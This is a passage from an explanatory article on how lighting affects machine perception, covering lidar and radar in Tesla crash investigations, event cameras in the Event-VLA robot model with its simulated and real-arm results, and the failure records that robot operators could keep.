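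Lidar sends out its own laser pulses and times their return, so the colour of street lamps or car paint has little effect on the measured distance. Radar uses longer waves, which pass through fog and dust more easily but give a less detailed picture. Neither can detect the colour of a traffic light, so vehicles that carry them still need cameras. As Newsday reports, other makers of autonomous vehicles add lidar to their cameras, which costs more, and Musk has dismissed it as unnecessary. The crashes can't show whether he is right without a comparison of similar cars with and without the extra sensor. NHTSA has asked Tesla for tests in poor visibility from before and after it dropped radar, which could provide part of such a comparison.

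Correcting the image, as in *RawVLA*, or using a specially designed network, such as CARROT, requires less extra hardware, but both approaches need some usable signal in the image.

Training data recorded on site includes the actual lamps, floor and camera position, which no simulator is certain to reproduce. But a team that records for a week in June has no examples of low winter sun, and a shop that replaces its lamps may need new recordings. The model can also learn to use the light to tell which task to do, for example if staff record all the shelf-stocking in the morning and all the cleaning at night.

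### An extra camera for the dark

An event camera takes no ordinary pictures. Each pixel reports when the logarithm of its brightness changes by more than a set amount. The logarithm turns the product of light and reflectance from the first section into a sum:

log(pixel) = log(illuminant) + log(reflectance)

An event camera responds to the ratio between the light at a pixel at one moment and the next, so the brightness of a steady lamp cancels out. Suppose the edge between a pale cup, which reflects 80% of the light, and a dark table, which reflects 20%, moves across a pixel. The pixel's value falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in good light, and from 0.04 to 0.01 under a lamp one-twentieth as strong. An ordinary camera measures a difference of 0.6 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, while the event camera measures a fourfold drop in both. As the light dims, random noise eventually swamps the signal,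 but at a lower light level than in an ordinary image.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-VLA*, added such a camera to a vision-language-action model. Their software collects the events from the last 40 milliseconds into three maps, one of very recent changes, one of changes that stand out from their surroundings, and one of all the activity in that time. For the first map, each pixel adds up its events with the weight

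exp(−age / 3 ms)

so an event that is 3 milliseconds old counts for 37% of a new one, and one that is 10 milliseconds old for less than 4%.

The ordinary images and the instruction go through the pretrained model. The event maps enter only afterwards, through a learned gate that controls how much they influence the movement. This adds about 2 milliseconds to a 162-millisecond calculation, whereas feeding the events into the main model added 63 milliseconds and worked no better. With the events switched off, the model still succeeded in 96.2% of simulated LIBERO tasks in normal light, so it had not lost its ability to work from ordinary images.

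In the hardest simulated test, the team darkened the camera images about 27-fold at mid-grey, blurred them slightly, and added noise about four times as strong as the signal. Event-VLA succeeded in 95.6% of attempts, compared with 61.2 to 69.6% for three camera-only models. The camera-only models did surprisingly well with such images, possibly in part because of the memorised object positions that Zhou and colleagues found on LIBERO.

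The simulated events probably make the method look better than it is. LIBERO has no event camera, so a separate network produced the event maps from the simulator's video, apparently from frames without the added darkness. A real event camera would add noise in a dark room. The trials on a real arm are therefore more informative. They covered four tasks, such as putting a tennis ball in a box and ringing a bell, with 40 trials for each model in each lighting condition.

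| Light | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Event-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Low | 55.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| Nearly dark | 15.0% | 12.5% | 52.5% |

In near-darkness, the true success rate could be from about 37 to 67% for Event-VLA and from about 7 to 29% for π0, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. In low light, Event-VLA's lead is five or six trials out of 40, which could be luck. The extra camera made no clear difference in normal light, so it would be hard to justify for a robot that always works in a lit room.

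In one of Liu and colleagues' trials, the target had little contrast with its surroundings and moved little relative to the camera, so it triggered too few events and the robot misjudged its position. An object that stays still in front of a still camera triggers none. A flickering lamp triggers too many, because its light changes everywhere at once and the lamp's term no longer cancels. Event-VLA's maps also contain no colour, so a robot that has to choose between a red ball and a blue one in the dark still depends on its ordinary camera. The operator has to align the event camera with the others and keep them synchronised. The team tested Event-VLA on only a few tasks and in three kinds of light.

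### The records that are missing

A useful record of failures would also include successful attempts. If a shop robot fails in 30 of 100 attempts at dusk and 30 of 1,000 at noon, it fails ten times as often at dusk, but from the failure counts alone the light would seem to make no difference. Operators could work out these rates by logging the time, the place and the camera's exposure setting for every attempt. Most cameras can supply the exposure setting automatically.

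Records of failures would also need to include some images from just before the mistake, preferably as raw sensor values. A finished image may show a white patch where the raw data still contain an outline, and an engineer can compare the two to decide whether to repair the camera processing or the policy. A second person could then repeat the attempt with the same objects in the same places, changing only the light. If the robot succeeds several times under the old lamp and fails several times under the new one, the light is very likely the cause.

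Finally, developers would have to publish which lamps, surfaces and times of day their training covered, and whether the variety came from recordings, repainted images or a randomised simulator. Without those details, even a perfect log of failures could show that a robot is sensitive to light, but not whether randomisation had failed or developers had never tried it.
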